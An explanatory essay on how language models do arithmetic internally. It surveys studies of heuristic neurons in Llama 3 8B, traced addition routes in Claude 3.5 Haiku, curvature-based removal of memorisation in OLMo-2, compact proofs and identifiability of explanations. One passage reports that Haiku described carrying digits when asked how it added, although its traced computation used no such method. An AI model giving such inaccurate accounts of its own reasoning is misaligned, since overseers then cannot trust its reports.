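Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they don't seem to use one tidy procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Most of the published detail is about Llama 3 8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

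To find the components that matter for arithmetic, the researchers first gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. This identified a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network, which produce the answer.

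They then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity. The circuit alone scored 0.96 on a scale where the whole model scores 1. This is less impressive than 96% accuracy would be, because the scale measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, and the test used only problems the model already got right.

Within each of those feed-forward blocks, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for a high score. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, a rule based on that range leaves 31 candidates. A rule that the answer ends in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could separate those. In the model, each neuron only changes the scores slightly, and the right answer scores highest because many neurons raise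 its score at once.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort. They predicted that switching off all the neurons for one rule would mainly hurt the problems to which it applies, and on average it did. Accuracy fell by about 29 points from 95%. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules relevant to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off as many neurons from irrelevant rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

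The explanation accounts for the model's successes better than its mistakes. The researchers expected to find fewer relevant neurons for the sums Llama 3 8B gets wrong, but those sums had more. The neurons did give the right answer less total support on those sums, but only slightly.

### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial results. To add 36 and 59, it uses one route to estimate the sum at about 92 and another to find that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The second route in effect uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, so recall is one step of the calculation.

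Individual neurons usually help represent several features, so researchers traced these routes through a substitute network whose parts are easier to recognise. They then tested the account by reversing the activity of particular features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact, as predicted, and the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

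The feature for 6 + 9 also responds in academic citations, where the model can work out a journal's year of publication by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

There is no single figure for how much of Haiku's addition these routes explain. The substitute network also reproduces the original's activity with an average error of about 22%.

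When someone asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the text it learned from, but the traced routes show no sign of this method.

### Removing weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate recall from calculation without tracing every circuit. They sorted a model's weights by *curvature*, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when the weights change.

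A memorised passage depends sharply on particular combinations of weights, called directions, so curvature in those directions is high for that passage. But different passages depend on different directions. When curvature is averaged over a lot of text, it is therefore low for the directions used to recite particular passages and high for the directions that many inputs share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of only 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

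Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from about 20 million tokens. In two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward block of three later layers, they kept the highest-curvature directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They then tested the model again.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
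| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model exactly completed 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9%. It still recited 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

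The arithmetic result is the hardest to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, correctly finding flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate them using precise directions that few other tasks need.

The edit can't distinguish calculation from recall, because average curvature reflects how widely the model uses a direction, not the purpose it serves. A circuit that added perfectly but was active only in the small share of text containing sums could also have low average curvature. Facts showed a similar pattern. Accuracy hardly changed on some of the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on company chief executives, which were among the rarest. So the decline in arithmetic along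 with recitation doesn't show that the model recites its sums.

The good results for logic also call for some caution. A model that only guesses on a true-or-false test scores about 50%, so "percentage of the original score" can hide a real loss. In the paper's own example of improved logic, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False, but it grouped the terms in the wrong order and wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. Its answer was still right because its grouping ended in "and False", which makes the whole expression False whatever comes before it.

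*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports another limit of curvature, measured here with respect to the input rather than the weights. In image generators, a gap between the curvature for training images and for other images marked the shift to memorisation, but the curvature at a single image did not show how many copies of it were in the training data.

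### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Intervention results are usually averages over a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard, that an explanation should help prove how accurate a network is over all possible inputs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Each network has 8,320 parameters, or about 266,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter. A full table of answers would take about 4 million bits even if it ignored the order of the numbers, so these networks are too small to store one.

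One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list. This gives the exact figure, 99.92% on average, and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

A shorter proof has to use the networks' mechanism. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whichever gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and switching off the parts that track it left accuracy unchanged. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, assume the worst possible order, and use the results to bound the errors in all other lists.

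| Proof | Operations | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 points of accuracy, so the explanation behind it must capture most of what matters. A proof that relied on a false mechanism would give a much weaker guarantee or none. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by other methods, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter and tighter.

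The third proof is 16 times shorter again, but its guarantee falls to 70%, even though the networks are as accurate as before. The difference comes from small leftover effects that nobody has explained. Suppose there are 100 of them, each adding or subtracting 0.1 from a score. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1. But a proof has to cover the case where all 100 have the same sign, which gives a total of 10. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle to the method. They used lists of four numbers because those were the longest for which they could run every case.

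### How internal evidence can mislead

More than one explanation can reproduce a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are *identifiable*, meaning whether the evidence can single out one of them.

Suppose a network has to detect when exactly one of two switches is on. One circuit could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Another could check for "first on, second off" or "first off, second on". If the network contains both circuits and either is enough, a researcher who isolates the first will find that it reproduces every answer, which makes it look like the whole explanation. But switching it off will change none of the answers, because the second circuit still produces them, and this makes the first look irrelevant.

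Two research groups have explained GPT-J's arithmetic differently. Nikankin and colleagues describe it as a collection of rough rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model as representing numbers as points on a helix and adding them by turning the helix like a clock hand. They found that the helix has a strong causal role in addition and subtraction.

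The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule about last digits, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like a wave. Other patterns fit only one account. In Haiku, for instance, some features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which waves don't describe well.

Researchers also disagree about which components perform the arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that feed-forward blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers compute properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues found that attention heads mostly copy information and that feed-forward blocks compute both the size and these properties. They point out that the other study used models with extra training in arithmetic, which could explain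 the difference.

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not tell you where to edit the model to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between where causal tests locate facts and where edits work. Researchers often check a location by editing it to see whether the model's answer changes, but a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the causal signal is stronger.

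A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. In the clock network, Nanda and colleagues found six strong frequencies in the table that represents the input numbers, but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five, so examining the table alone would have given the wrong count. For the same reason, training a classifier to read the answer from a model's internal state isn't enough to show how the model produced it. Nikankin and colleagues trained such classifiers and found that the answer became readable from layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, but they still needed interventions to show which neurons produced it.

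Researchers also choose the categories. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by looking for patterns that people recognise, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the cases it responded to most strongly and the cases the rule covers exceeded 0.6. They acknowledge that the model may divide the cases differently.

### Testing the claim that a model calculates sums

Llama 3 8B's size doesn't support the claim that it calculates sums when the answer is no more than 1,000. A table of all 501,501 such sums would take about 5 million bits, far less than the model can hold.

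The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition have at least 26 million weights between them. Even at 2 bits per weight, they could hold the addition table ten times over, so narrowing the search to these neurons doesn't rule out recall.

A behavioural test can measure accuracy. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 random sums right, its accuracy over the whole range is probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. But half a million short sums could easily all occur in a web-sized training set, so a high score doesn't show whether the model calculated or recalled its answers. An investigator could tell more reliably with Pythia 6.9B, whose training data is public, by testing only sums that never appear in that data.

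Switching off a rule's neurons mainly damages the sums that the rule covers, and each rule covers a great many sums. This is good evidence that the model builds answers from shared partial rules instead of storing a separate entry for every pair of numbers. The evidence therefore supports saying that the model calculates, if calculating means combining such rules. It counts against the claim that the model follows a procedure that works for any two numbers, because the rules the researchers found are approximate and the model makes mistakes.

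The clock network makes a useful comparison because the researchers controlled its training data.

| Evidence | Clock network | Llama 3 8B, answers up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Has room for the full table, so no conclusion | Has room for the full table, so no conclusion |
| Behaviour | Gets nearly all of about 8,900 unseen sums right, so it isn't only recalling | Gets most sums right, but may have seen them all |
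| Intervention | Adds by combining positions on five dials | Combines many approximate rules |

The behavioural test is enough to rule out pure recall in the clock network, though only the internal evidence shows how the network adds. A network that only recalled stored answers, even if it reused each answer to *a + b* for *b + a*, would still be unable to answer about 6,300 of the 8,900 test sums.

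Neither result shows how Llama 3 8B adds longer numbers, because the experiments used only numbers that fit into one token, and the model splits longer ones into several.
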